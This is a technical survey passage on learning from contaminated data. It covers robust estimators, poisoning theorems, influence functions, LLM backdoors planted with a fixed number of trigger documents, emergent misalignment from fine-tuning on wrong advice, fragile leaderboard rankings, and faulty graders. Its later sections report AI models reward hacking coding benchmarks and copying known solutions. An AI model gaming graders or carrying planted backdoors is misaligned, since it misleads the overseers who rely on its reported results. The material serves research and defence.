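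The leverage example from classical regression shows how gradients can reveal an outlier that has a small residual. It has five correct points at y = 0, with x between −2 and 2, and a wrong one at x = y = 100. Fitting a line through the origin by least squares gives a slope of 0.999. The wrong point has a residual of 0.1, while the correct points at either end have residuals of 2. A filter that removed the points with the largest loss would delete correct data. But a point's gradient is its residual times x, which is −10 for the wrong point and at most 4 for the others. SEVER would remove the wrong point first, and the slope would return to 0.

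SEVER's guarantee holds if the good examples' gradients have variance at most σ² in every direction, for every setting of the parameters. With probability at least 0.9, the method then finds parameters where the gradient of the true loss is no larger than a constant times σ√ε, plus any error from imperfect training. This limit doesn't depend on the number of parameters. If the loss is convex and the parameters are confined to a bounded region, a small gradient also means that the loss is close to its minimum, but this doesn't follow for a neural network.

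Diakonikolas and colleagues tested SEVER on ridge regression models and support vector machines. The tasks included predicting the activity of drug molecules from 410 features and recognising spam among Enron emails from 5,116 features. They added bad points designed to get past other filters, such as those that remove points with a large loss or gradient.

| Task | Bad points added | Error with no bad points | Other filters | SEVER |
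|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug activity (mean squared error) | 10% | 1.23 | 1.51–2.33 | 1.42 |
| Spam (share misclassified) | 1% | 3% | 13.4–20.5% | 7.3% |

On the regression tasks, most of the other filters did worse than removing nothing. They deleted mainly good points, which left the bad ones with more influence. The test setup helped SEVER, since the researchers used the true share of bad points to decide how many to remove and chose the regularisation strength on clean data.

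With 3% bad points in the spam data, SEVER's error rose as high as 13.5%. The researchers traced this to 6 of the 48 attacks, in which the model's initial predictions matched the labels of some bad emails by a wide enough margin that their gradients were zero, so SEVER couldn't detect them. After SEVER removed other bad emails, the model changed and these emails had large gradients. A third round of filtering reduced the error to at most 7.4% on all six attacks.

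In a large network, the same problem could affect every wrong label. Once the network has memorised its training set, all the gradients are close to zero, so filtering has to start before then, as a robust loss does. The theory covers neural networks, but the published experiments don't include any.

The amount of data required is another obstacle. With a billion trainable parameters and ε = 0.01, d/ε is 100 billion examples, whereas a preference dataset may have 100,000 pairs. If 100,000 gradients were pure noise with variance 1 in every direction, the largest sample variance in any direction would be about 10,200, so the extra variance of 9 in the earlier example would be impossible to detect. For linear regression with squared error, the sample size in the SEVER theorem grows with the fifth power of d.

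Real gradients vary more in some directions than in others, so the effective number of dimensions may be much smaller than the number of parameters. But Diakonikolas and colleagues note that real data often have a few directions of naturally large variance, which violates SEVER's main assumption. A filter might then remove good examples because they are extreme in one of those directions.

### When honest sources disagree

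*Sever* assumes that the good data all come from one distribution. *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2022) argues that this is unrealistic for language models, because people write and believe different things. Users would complete "vaccines are" in different ways, and a malicious user can hide among them.

They support the argument with a lower bound. Suppose 1,000 users each submit a vector of length at most Δ, one user is malicious, and the developer wants the mean of the other 999. Now suppose 999 users submit −Δ along some direction and one submits +Δ. If the odd one out is malicious, the honest mean is −Δ. If the malicious user is one of the others, the odd one out is an honest person with an unusual view, and the honest mean is −Δ + 2Δ/999. The developer sees the same data in both cases, so any estimate must be off by at least Δ/999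 in one of them. With f malicious users among N, the minimum worst-case error is

f/(N − f) · Δ

El-Mhamdi and colleagues expect Δ to grow like √d, because the length of a vector with d coordinates of similar size grows that way. For a model with 10¹² parameters, Δ would be about a million. One malicious user in a thousand would cause an error of about 1,000, or a squared error of about a million.

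Even with these numbers, the error is only a thousandth of Δ. If the developer shortens any vector longer than Δ to length Δ and takes the mean, the error is at most 2f/N · Δ, about twice the lower bound. The theorem therefore shows that a developer can't prevent a malicious user from having about as much influence as an honest user with unusual views, but not that a few users can take control of the model.

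El-Mhamdi and colleagues would answer that there may be many malicious users. They note that Facebook removed 6 billion fake accounts in 2019, and that honest users also write hate speech and misinformation. They agree that learning can be secure when most users are honest and each supplies plenty of data from the same distribution.

### The poison of dimensionality

Hoang (2024), in *The poison of dimensionality*, makes a stronger claim, that a small share of bad data can take complete control of a large model despite a robust defence. The theorem covers linear and logistic regression with D parameters, H honest examples and P poisoned ones. Training uses gradient descent, but replaces the average gradient with either the geometric median or a clipped mean, which shortens long gradients before averaging them. The honest inputs must be isotropic, meaning that they are equally likely to point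 in any direction. If

D ≥ 169 · H²/P²

and there are enough honest examples (at least 6,272 · D · log D), then for any model an attacker chooses, there is almost certainly a set of P poisoned examples that makes it a stationary point. Training that reaches a stationary point stays there.

The reason is the same one that makes the geometric median weak. In high dimensions, honest gradients are nearly perpendicular to one another and to the direction in which the model should move. When each is scaled to length 1, their average has a length of at most 12/√D, so the sum of H of them has a length of at most about 12H/√D. The attacker can point all the poisoned gradients in one direction, so their sum can have a length of up to P. The attacker wins when P exceeds 12H/√D, which is the condition in the theorem apart from a slightly larger constant.

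If there is one poisoned example for every 100 honest ones, the theorem applies to models with at least about 1.7 million parameters, provided there are at least 150 billion honest examples. To attack the geometric median in linear regression, the attacker draws ordinary-looking inputs and labels them exactly as the target model would. At the target model's parameters, every poisoned gradient is then zero, and the honest gradients point in too many different directions to pull the geometric median away from zero.

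Ordinary least squares would resist this attack much better. With 1% poisoned examples of this kind, its solution moves only about 1% of the way from the correct model to the target. The geometric median protects against a single enormous gradient, which could ruin a least-squares fit, but it ignores the gradients' lengths, which in this case would help the clean data outweigh the poisoned examples.

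The theorem also doesn't show that training with the geometric median will reach the attacker's target. If the honest labels contain no noise, the correct model is a stationary point too, and where training ends depends on where it starts. The result for the clipped mean is more worrying because, in these two kinds of regression, clipping each example's gradient amounts to minimising a convex loss, so every stationary point is a global minimum.

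Hoang's experiments used two other defences, the coordinate-wise median and a trimmed mean that drops the most extreme values in each coordinate. In the simulated tasks, the model had 5,000 honest examples and used only the d most informative features. The attacker inserted gradients that pushed the model away from the correct solution. As d grew, the error first fell and then rose, until the trained model was worse than one whose coefficients were all zero. For linear regression, two poisoned examples out of 5,002 seriously harmed training with the trimmed mean. The best number of features fell as the number of poisoned examples rose.

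A classifier for images of digits and clothing showed the same pattern when it was trained with the trimmed mean and at least one gradient in each batch of about 1,000 was poisoned. In these experiments the attacker could choose gradients directly at every step. Choosing the data gives an attacker equivalent control in linear and logistic regression, but someone who adds documents to a language model's training set has less control.

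### Assumptions a developer can reject

A developer need not assume that the attacker controls everything about a bad example. In preference training, developers usually choose the prompts and a model writes the answers, so a careless or malicious annotator controls only the label. Hoang estimates that in high dimensions, changing labels alone is √D times less harmful than choosing the inputs as well. This doesn't apply to web text, where an attacker can write the whole document.

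The developer also doesn't have to give every source the same weight. El-Mhamdi and colleagues try to estimate the mean over all honest users and assume that only the submitted data distinguishes honest users from malicious ones. In practice, a developer can check where data came from, pay known annotators, or compare submissions with a small trusted set. El-Mhamdi and colleagues themselves recommend certifying data providers.

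A third doubtful assumption is that distance between parameters measures harm. Swapping two hidden units in a neural network, together with their connections, changes many parameters but leaves every output the same. An error of 1,000 spread over 10¹² parameters could leave the model's behaviour unchanged or change it completely.

Hoang's isotropy assumption is also unlikely to hold for a pretrained network, whose gradients depend on its architecture and training data. Hoang argues only informally that the result might extend to neural networks, and expects that they would need more parameters before an attacker could take full control. The theorem also doesn't cover defences such as SEVER. For linear regression, SEVER's error remains proportional to √ε in any number of dimensions, so high dimension alone doesn't make robust learning impossible. But achieving that error would require far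 more samples than any real dataset contains.

Developers have to assume that honest people disagree. If a tenth of annotators prefer a different kind of answer, their gradients may share a direction just as an attacker's would, and no calculation on the gradients alone can determine whether they came from honest annotators or an attacker.

### Gradient clipping

Most developers of large language models clip gradients during training. They usually average the gradients over a batch and, if the average is longer than a chosen limit, shrink it to that limit. This keeps one unusual batch from changing the model too much, but it doesn't limit how much any one example contributes to the average.

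Suppose 99 examples in a batch each have the gradient (1, 0) and one outlier has (0, 1000). The average is (0.99, 10). Clipping this average to length 1 gives (0.10, 0.995), so the outlier still almost entirely determines the direction of the step. If the developer instead clips each example's gradient to length 1 before averaging, the result is (0.99, 0.01). The outlier then has no more influence on the step than any other example, much as in the Huber loss. Clipping per example takes more computation, and developers use it mainly in training methods designed to protect privacy.

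Even per-example clipping does little about wrong labels. *Can gradient clipping mitigate label noise?* (Menon et al., 2020) proved that standard clipping does not in general make a classifier robust to label noise. Under the logistic loss, when the model favors the correct label by a margin of 5, a wrong label produces a gradient nearly 150 times as large as the correct label does. Clipping the gradient at 0.5 only reduces the ratio to about 75.

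Menon and colleagues proposed a variant that changes the loss where the model gives the label a low probability p. Above a threshold 1/τ, the loss is −log p as usual. Below it, the loss becomes the straight line

log τ + 1 − τp

Below the threshold, the force of a label is then τ · p · (1 − p), which falls to zero as p does. With τ = 2, the wrong label at a margin of 5 exerts a force of 0.013, only twice that of a correct one. The loss is therefore redescending, like that of Hölder-DPO, and has the same weakness when the mistakes follow a pattern.

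### Robust aggregation across machines

Developers train large models on many machines at once. Each machine computes a gradient on its share of the data, and the system averages the results. Robust aggregation replaces this average with a median, a trimmed mean or another robust estimate, so that a faulty or malicious machine can't control the update.

Robust aggregation doesn't help with bad data spread evenly across machines. Suppose a developer shuffles a dataset with 1% wrong labels and gives 1,000 examples to each of 1,000 machines. Every machine receives about 10 wrong labels, so all the gradients are biased in roughly the same way, and their median is as biased as their mean. Robust aggregation is more useful when the machines belong to different people, as in federated learning, where phones or hospitals train a shared model without pooling their data.

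A developer can get a similar benefit in a data centre by grouping examples by source. A website that contributes 10,000 bad pages then counts as one source instead of 10,000 examples. Hoang recommends such grouping and conjectures that it also raises the number of parameters at which an attacker can take over, because a gradient averaged over many honest examples is more informative than one from a single example.

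But grouping makes differences between honest sources matter more. Most sources contain no text in a given rare language, so their gradients for parameters that matter only for that language are close to zero. A coordinate-wise median would be close to zero too, so the model would never learn the language. An ordinary mean would preserve the signal from the few sources that contain it.

### Influence functions for language models

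The influence functions of classical statistics also offer a way to look for bad examples after training. For a trained model, the usual approximation of how much a training example z affects the loss on some query q is

influence = −(gradient of q) · H⁻¹ · (gradient of z)

Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. Multiplying by its inverse accounts for how easily the parameters move in each direction. For a model with 52 billion parameters, H would have about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries, far too many to store.

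Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic found a workable approximation in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023). They approximated each layer's part of the matrix separately by combining two much smaller matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this replaces 10¹² entries with about 2 million. They also avoided computing gradients for the whole training set by first selecting texts that shared distinctive words with the query.

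"Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions" applied influence functions to models with up to 52 billion parameters. Influence was usually spread over many training texts instead of coming from one that the model repeated. In smaller models, the most influential texts often shared particular words with the query, while in larger ones they were more often related in meaning, sometimes across languages. A text's influence nearly disappeared when its key phrases appeared in the opposite order from the query, which suggests that a model trained on "A is B" may learn little about "B is A".

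The calculation can be unstable because it divides by the curvature of the loss. If the curvature in some direction is estimated as 0.01 but is really 0.005, the calculation multiplies the gradient by 100 when it should multiply it by 200. Researchers therefore add a constant, called damping, to the curvature. With damping of 0.1, the two factors become 9.1 and 9.5, so the error hardly matters, but the result no longer describes the effect of fully retraining the model.

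Bae and colleagues showed in 2022 that influence functions often poorly predict the effect of retraining a neural network without a given example. The functions better predict the effect of adjusting the trained network while keeping it near its current outputs and parameters. In 2024, Li and colleagues found that influence functions performed poorly in most settings on fine-tuned language models. An example that the model has memorised also has a gradient close to zero, so the formula with damping gives it little influence. Memorised mistakes can therefore be as hard to find with influence functions as with SEVER.

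In 2025, Ilyas and Engstrom introduced MAGIC, a more accurate method that differentiates through the whole training run to calculate how the final model's output depends on the weight of each training example. Its predictions closely matched the results of retraining with some of the data removed. The calculation applies to a single run with its random choices fixed, and the developer has to repeat it for every output of interest. MAGIC is therefore better suited to investigating a few known failures than to searching a large training set for unnoticed mistakes.

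## How little bad data can change a large model or its ranking?

About 250 bad documents can give a language model a hidden behaviour, whether it trains on 12 billion tokens or 260 billion. Making a model give harmful answers in general seems to take far more bad data, a quarter or more of a fine-tuning set. Classical robust statistics measures bad data by its share of the whole dataset, ε, but for a language model the share among similar inputs is often more informative. Model rankings can also depend on very little data. On one popular leaderboard, removing two of 57,477 votes changed which model came first.

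### A near-constant number of documents

Training data is poisoned when someone has planted it to change a model's behaviour. Earlier studies of poisoned pretraining data assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, 0.1% would be about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a small fixed number of documents would be enough.

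The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smallest on half and twice that amount. The planted documents linked a trigger phrase to gibberish to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only in response to a particular cue. The attack succeeded if the model wrote gibberish after the phrase but behaved normally otherwise.

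The attack failed with 100 planted documents but worked with 250 at every model size, and was about equally strong in all the models. Those 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest model was no better protected, even though it was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

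In an experiment that took less compute, Souly and colleagues resumed the pretraining of a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model from its halfway point. This time the trigger made the model switch from English to German. They varied the share of planted examples from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success depended mainly on how many planted examples the model had seen so far. The model needed more planted examples when many came in the same batch. Souly and colleagues suspect the model has to take a certain number of separate training steps on the planted data.

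Fine-tuning gave the same pattern when the backdoor made Llama 3.1 8B comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. Increasing the ordinary data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter model that can use software tools. No backdoor worked with fewer than 750 bad examples, even when they made up nearly half of the data, and the share of bad data did not predict whether a backdoor would work.

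The pretraining result covers simple behaviours such as writing gibberish, which does little harm. The largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, so we don't know whether the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant for much larger models. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether the backdoors would survive realistic post-training, and they found that further pretraining on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) followed poisoned models through three later stages of training. The models almost never showed the planted behaviour on prompts without the trigger, so ordinary testing would probably miss it.

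### Wrong examples and general conduct

Bad data for one task can change how a model behaves on others. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks answered with insecure code, and the model began to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. They called this emergent misalignment.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and also produced it by training models on wrong advice in eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. They counted an answer as misaligned if it showed an intent to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical. When a user asked for ways to make money quickly, one model trained on bad car-maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than absurdly wrong advice.

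To find out how much wrong data it takes to cause misalignment, Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect answers in training sets of 6,000 examples. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the health answers were wrong, while 75% wrong answers in code produced only mild misalignment. They warn that other kinds of bad data can cause misalignment at much smaller shares.

Their explanation is that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many characters, some of them malicious or sarcastic. These characters are more likely to give bad advice, so fine-tuning on bad advice makes the model imitate them more, including their other habits. The evidence comes from a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. One feature, which normally responds to quotations from morally dubious characters, became more active in every misaligned model.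 Boosting it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it made the misaligned models behave better. The feature was already more active when 5% of the training data was wrong, although the model still gave no misaligned answers in the tests.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reproduced emergent misalignment in four models, in which 17–35% of answers were misaligned. Fine-tuning strengthened similar features in all four, including ones for sarcasm, manipulation and role-play.

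Ouyang, T and Jin (2025) found higher thresholds in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* They also fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples, each set from a single field, then asked it questions unrelated to that field. The table shows the percentage of answers that an AI judge rated harmful.

| Share of wrong examples | Code | Finance, obvious errors | Finance, subtle errors | Law, obvious errors | Law, subtle errors |
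|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0 | 22.5 | 38.9 | 29.7 | 46.5 |
| 75% | 0 | 9.5 | 5.0 | 2.3 | 0 |
| 50% or less | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The paper's table for health repeats the finance numbers exactly, presumably by mistake, so it can't be used to check OpenAI's figure of 25%. The two studies' results for code do conflict, possibly because Ouyang and colleagues ran their tests at temperature 0. At that setting the model always picks the most probable next token, so a misaligned answer that it gives only occasionally would not show up.

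The model's coding ability declined gradually as the share of wrong training examples rose. It gave poor or harmful answers to 3% of coding questions when 10% of the examples were wrong, 10% when half were wrong and 49% when 90% were wrong. The original GPT-4o gave such answers 4% of the time, so these coding results hardly support Ouyang and colleagues' conclusion that even 10–25% incorrect data is very damaging.

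Both studies kept the training set at 6,000 examples, so 25% always meant 1,500 wrong examples and 75% meant 4,500. We therefore can't tell from them whether the thresholds depend on the number of wrong examples or on their share. A further experiment by Wang and colleagues gives better evidence that correct data counteracts wrong data. They took the model that had become misaligned after 6,000 examples of insecure code and trained it on secure code. After 35 steps of four examples each, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Training on correct health advice instead worked nearly as well, leaving 0.5% misaligned. A small amount of good data outweighed a much larger amount of bad data, at least when the good data came last.

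### When clean data strengthens the effect

Clean data can also make bad data more effective. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told the language model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue number sequences for a user called Michael. The resulting lists contained no German words. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on 5,000 of these lists, and it never answered in German. When they added 100,000 number lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction, the fine-tuned copy answered Michael in German 72% of the time but still answered everyone else in English.

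Two other experiments used no such teacher model. In one, the bad examples were bird names that went out of use after the 19th century, and the trait was answering general questions like a person from that century. In the other, a small image classifier learned from pictures of the digits 0 to 4 that had a white patch in one corner and the wrong label "7". The researchers then tested it on patched pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9.

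| Trait, measured with the cue present | Bad examples | Rate without added clean data | Clean examples added | Rate with added clean data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering in German | 5,000 | 0% | 100,000 | 72.0% |
| Answering like a 19th-century person | 600 | 8.1% | 20,000 | 71.9% |
| Reading other digits as 7 | 500 | 9.8% | 9,000 | 60.5% |

In the experiment closest to a real safety problem, the bad examples were answers that game a task's marking criterion, each with a system prompt saying that the only goal was to pass the grading script. Developers use such prompts, called inoculation prompts, to stop bad behaviour in training from spreading to normal use. After training on 970 of these examples, 6.7% of the model's answers under that prompt were misaligned, compared with 4.3% before training. When Clarke and colleagues replaced 80% of the examples with ordinary answers under an ordinary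 prompt, the rate under the inoculation prompt rose to 15.7%, even though only 194 bad examples remained. Under the ordinary prompt, it stayed at about 4.5%. Testing the bad examples alone would therefore have made them seem nearly harmless.

Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model. Every bad example in the German experiment contains both a task (continuing a number sequence) and a cue (the name Michael), so either could explain the German. Regularisation favours the task, because it accounts for much more of the input than a name does. An ordinary question from Michael doesn't involve number sequences, so the model answers it in English. The clean examples contain the task without the German teacher, so they rule out the task as the explanation and leave the name.

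In this model, the fraction of the trait that appears in response to the cue is

L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + q·n))

Here p is the number of bad examples, n is the number of clean ones, and q measures how closely the clean tasks resemble the bad ones, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. The constants a and c set how strongly regularisation resists linking the trait to the task and to the cue, respectively, and a is much smaller than c. Clarke and colleagues chose a = 50 and c = 1,500 for illustration. With these values, 5,000 bad examples and no clean data give L = 0.03. Adding 1,000 clean examples of the same task raises L to 0.37, and adding 100,000 raises it to 0.76. Adding unrelated clean data leaves L at 0.03.

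The experiments mostly support this. When Clarke and colleagues removed the names from all the examples, the model stopped answering in German in all nine settings they tried. The same happened when they replaced the clean number lists with general instruction data. The model also produced no German when they trained it on the bad lists alone for as many steps as they used for the largest mixture, so the extra training can't be the cause. But in the misalignment experiment, general instruction data still raised the rate to 9.7%, so the clean data doesn't always have to be a close match.

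The experiments involved small models and no pretraining. Dilution isn't always necessary, since Gemma 3 4B learned to answer in German from the bad lists alone once it had about 50,000 of them. When a batch contained fewer than one bad example on average, adding more clean data lowered the rate again.

### Clean data that competes and clean data that doesn't

Most of these findings are consistent with each other if one measures contamination among similar inputs. Suppose a phrase appears in only 250 training documents, and gibberish follows it every time. Among documents containing the phrase, the contamination fraction is 100%, and billions of documents without the phrase don't change this. If another 10,000 documents contained the phrase followed by normal text, the fraction would be 2.4%, and a model that had learned the frequencies would write gibberish after the phrase about 2.4% of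 the time.

When a behaviour is tied to a rare cue, even a very large dataset contains no examples that counteract it. Errors in general behaviour are different because correct examples cover the same situations. If 25% of the health advice in a training set is wrong, the other 75% still shows the model how to answer the same kind of question correctly.

The design of Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment fits this account. For every harmful request that contained the trigger and received a compliant answer, they included one that lacked the trigger and received a refusal. The data they increased from 1,000 to 100,000 examples were harmless requests, which did not conflict with either kind of example.

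The regression formula leads to a similar conclusion. As the amount of similar clean data grows, L approaches 1/(1 + c/p), which depends on the number of bad examples, p, but not on their share. With c = 1,500, this limit is 0.03 for 50 bad examples, 0.25 for 500 and 0.77 for 5,000. That would explain why attacks need a minimum number of examples but no minimum share. But Clarke and colleagues didn't design the formula for pretraining, so the resemblance is only suggestive.

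In a study by Schrodi and colleagues, a student model picked up a bias from its teacher's data without any cue. Taking 25% of the data from an unbiased teacher nearly stopped the transfer, as one would expect when clean data competes directly with bad data. A result from Rando and Tramèr is harder to explain this way. They tried to plant a universal backdoor through preference data, and it failed when less than about 5% of the data was bad, even though the backdoor relied on a trigger. But Souly and colleagues point out that earlier poisoning studies of post-training didn't vary the mixture of clean and bad data, so this threshold may also depend on the number of bad examples rather than their percentage.

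Bad data has a limited effect on an average when it makes up a tiny share of the total. Under Huber's contamination model, bad data making up 0.00016% of a normally distributed sample could move its median by only about two millionths of a standard deviation. A backdoor also hardly affects a model's average error, because ordinary text almost never contains the trigger. Developers who know that nearly all their data is clean can therefore be fairly confident about how the model behaves on typical inputs, but not on rare ones.

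### Dropping a few data points

A conclusion can rest on very few data points even when nobody has planted bad data. Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020) test for this in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* by looking for the small set of points whose removal would change a result the most. Checking every set is impractical. With 400 data points there are about a billion ways to remove four, and at one second per analysis, trying them all would take 33 years.

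Their method uses an approximation based on the influence function:

1. Calculate each data point's influence on the result.
2. Select the points that hold the result up the most, up to the share of the data one is willing to drop.
3. Remove them and repeat the analysis once.

Any reversal found in the third step is real, because it comes from a full analysis of the remaining data. But the method can miss reversals that a complete search would find.

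In a study of small loans in Mexico, one observation out of 16,500 determined whether the loans appeared to raise or lower household profits. In a large study of public health insurance in Oregon, removing less than 1% of the data reversed some of the estimated effects on health. Other results that Broderick and colleagues examined still held with 5% or even 10% of the data removed.

Broderick and colleagues trace this sensitivity to a signal that is weak compared with the noise in the data. Outliers and small samples don't fully explain it. Suppose a million measurements follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 1. The standard error is 0.001, so the mean is 20 standard errors above zero and significantly positive by any ordinary test. Yet removing the largest 1% of the measurements lowers the mean to about −0.007. Collecting more data of the same kind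 wouldn't help, because removing the largest 1% would have the same effect. Using the median would help only a little, since removing the largest 1.6% would make it negative too.

The breakdown point describes how an estimator behaves on the worst possible data, whereas this test applies to one conclusion from one dataset. When a result fails the test, Broderick and colleagues recommend more caution about applying it to a slightly different population, where the few decisive cases might be missing, but they don't advise discarding it.

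### Leaderboards

On Chatbot Arena, people vote for the better of two language models' answers. The site ranks the models by fitting a Bradley-Terry model to the votes, much as developers fit a reward model to preference pairs. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) adapted the test by Broderick and colleagues to such rankings. The researchers started with the pairs of models with the closest scores and looked for the votes that did most to keep one ahead of the other. A Bradley-Terry model is quick to fit, so checking about 50,000 votes took less than three minutes on a personal computer.

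The table shows how many votes or games had to be dropped to swap first and second place. It includes two sports rankings for comparison.

| Ranking | Judge | Dropped | Total | Share dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 2 | 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | – | 17 | 109,892 | 0.015% |
| Chatbot Arena | Language model | 9 | 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena | People | 28 | 29,845 | 0.094% |
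| Webdev Arena | People | 18 | 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | People | 61 | 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | Language model | 40 | 2,400 | 1.7% |
| ATP tennis | – | 6 | 278 | 2.2% |
| MT-bench | People | 92 | 3,355 | 2.7% |

In the two decisive votes on Chatbot Arena, a leading GPT-4 version lost to much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th. Unexpected results like these affect the scores most, just as wrong labels have the most effect on preference pairs with a wide margin. A stronger language model judged both votes to be atypical, but they weren't necessarily mistakes. The voters may have had unusual tastes, or the weaker model may have given the better answer.

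Nobody disputes who won a basketball game, yet the basketball ranking is more sensitive than most of the leaderboards. First place can therefore be fragile even when the votes are sound, perhaps because the two best competitors are almost equally good. In that case, a swap between them matters little. Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench is more robust because it uses 80 carefully designed questions and expert judges. Another possible reason is that it compares only six models, so the gap between the top two may be wider.

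Replacing human voters with a language model didn't make the rankings consistently more or less robust. Chatbot Arena also publishes ranks based on confidence intervals, but on some of the leaderboards, removing a small share of votes meant that the sole leader by this method no longer held that position.

People can also manipulate a ranking deliberately. Huang and colleagues cite a study in which a few hundred rigged votes out of 1.7 million were enough to change the top of the Chatbot Arena ranking significantly. In another, replacing 10% of the votes with random ones moved two models by up to five places.

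To make rankings more stable, Huang and colleagues recommend asking voters how confident they are, choosing prompts that distinguish between strong models, and checking the quality of the votes. They also advise running the test before publishing a ranking. Developers use these leaderboards when they design new models, so an unstable first place can influence those designs.

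## What happens when the automatic grader is sometimes wrong?

Random mistakes by an automatic grader mostly slow training, because correct attempts still earn more reward on average. Consistent mistakes do more harm, because the policy can learn to produce a wrong answer that passes every time. Such mistakes are common in coding, where the grader is often a set of tests that programmers wrote for another purpose.

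### Correct work that fails and wrong work that passes

An automatic grader can fail a correct attempt (a false rejection) or accept a wrong one (a false pass). OpenAI found both errors in its 2026 audits of two popular coding benchmarks.

SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems from public software projects. The model reads a description of a fault, and its fix must pass tests that it can't see. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or 82 problems:

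| Fault | Share of the 138 problems |
|---|---|
| Tests insist on details of the implementation that the description doesn't give | 35.5% |
| Tests check for features that the description doesn't mention | 18.8% |
| Other faults | 5.1% |

In one problem, the tests import a function called "get_annotation". The description doesn't include that name, so a working fix that gives the function a different name fails.

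The 82 problems make up 16% of the benchmark. The audit was unlikely to find false passes, because it covered only problems that o3 often failed. If a test is too weak to catch a wrong fix, o3 will usually pass it, which keeps the problem out of the sample.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* later audited SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark with 731 public tasks, for both kinds of error. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks for closer review. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and human engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). The agents judged that 4.1% of all tasks had tests that let incomplete fixes pass, while the engineers put the figure at 9.4%. An independent audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found that 15–24% of the tasks were unsolvable because they were ambiguous or their tests were too narrow.

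Models can pass some broken tasks. The best score on SWE-bench Pro was 80.3%, or 587 tasks. If the engineers were right about all 249 broken tasks, only 482 were sound, so the best model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. Weak tests may explain some of these passes, and memory may explain others. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't specify, and the model's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the company that compiles the Artificial Analysis rankings had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

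False passes become more common when models look for weaknesses in the tests. *Hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them* examined GSO, a benchmark in which models try to make software run faster. On average, 30% of a model's solutions were reward hacks, meaning they exploited the scoring instead of doing the task. Reward hacks that passed the correctness tests made up 18% of all attempts.

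Training tasks have similar faults. Anthropic stopped changing its production reinforcement learning environments for about a month in April 2026 and reviewed them. ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘* reports that more than 10% had problems such as reward hacking, broken tasks or wrong settings. Xataka's *Anthropic detuvo el entrenamiento de su nueva IA por una sencilla razón* adds that human reviewers had dismissed some real warnings as false alarms.

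Even a grader that judges every final answer correctly can reward bad reasoning. Wang, Tian and colleagues point out in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) that a grader which checks only the answer gives the same score to a valid derivation and a lucky guess with invented steps.

### One wrong pass among eight attempts

The simplest version of GRPO only subtracts the group's mean reward from each attempt's reward. The usual version also divides by the standard deviation:

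advantage = (reward − group mean) / (group standard deviation)

Suppose all eight attempts are wrong but the grader passes one of them. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is √(0.125 × 0.875), or 0.33. The false pass gets an advantage of +2.65, and the other seven attempts get −0.38 each. Without the grader's mistake, all the rewards would have been 0 and the group would have had no effect on the policy.

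The advantages depend only on how many attempts pass:

| Passes out of eight | Advantage of each pass | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |

False passes therefore have the most influence on hard problems, and false rejections on easy ones. If all eight attempts are correct and the grader rejects one, training makes that correct attempt less likely, with a weight of 2.65. On a hard problem, rejecting the only correct attempt leaves all eight rewards equal, so the model learns nothing from those attempts.

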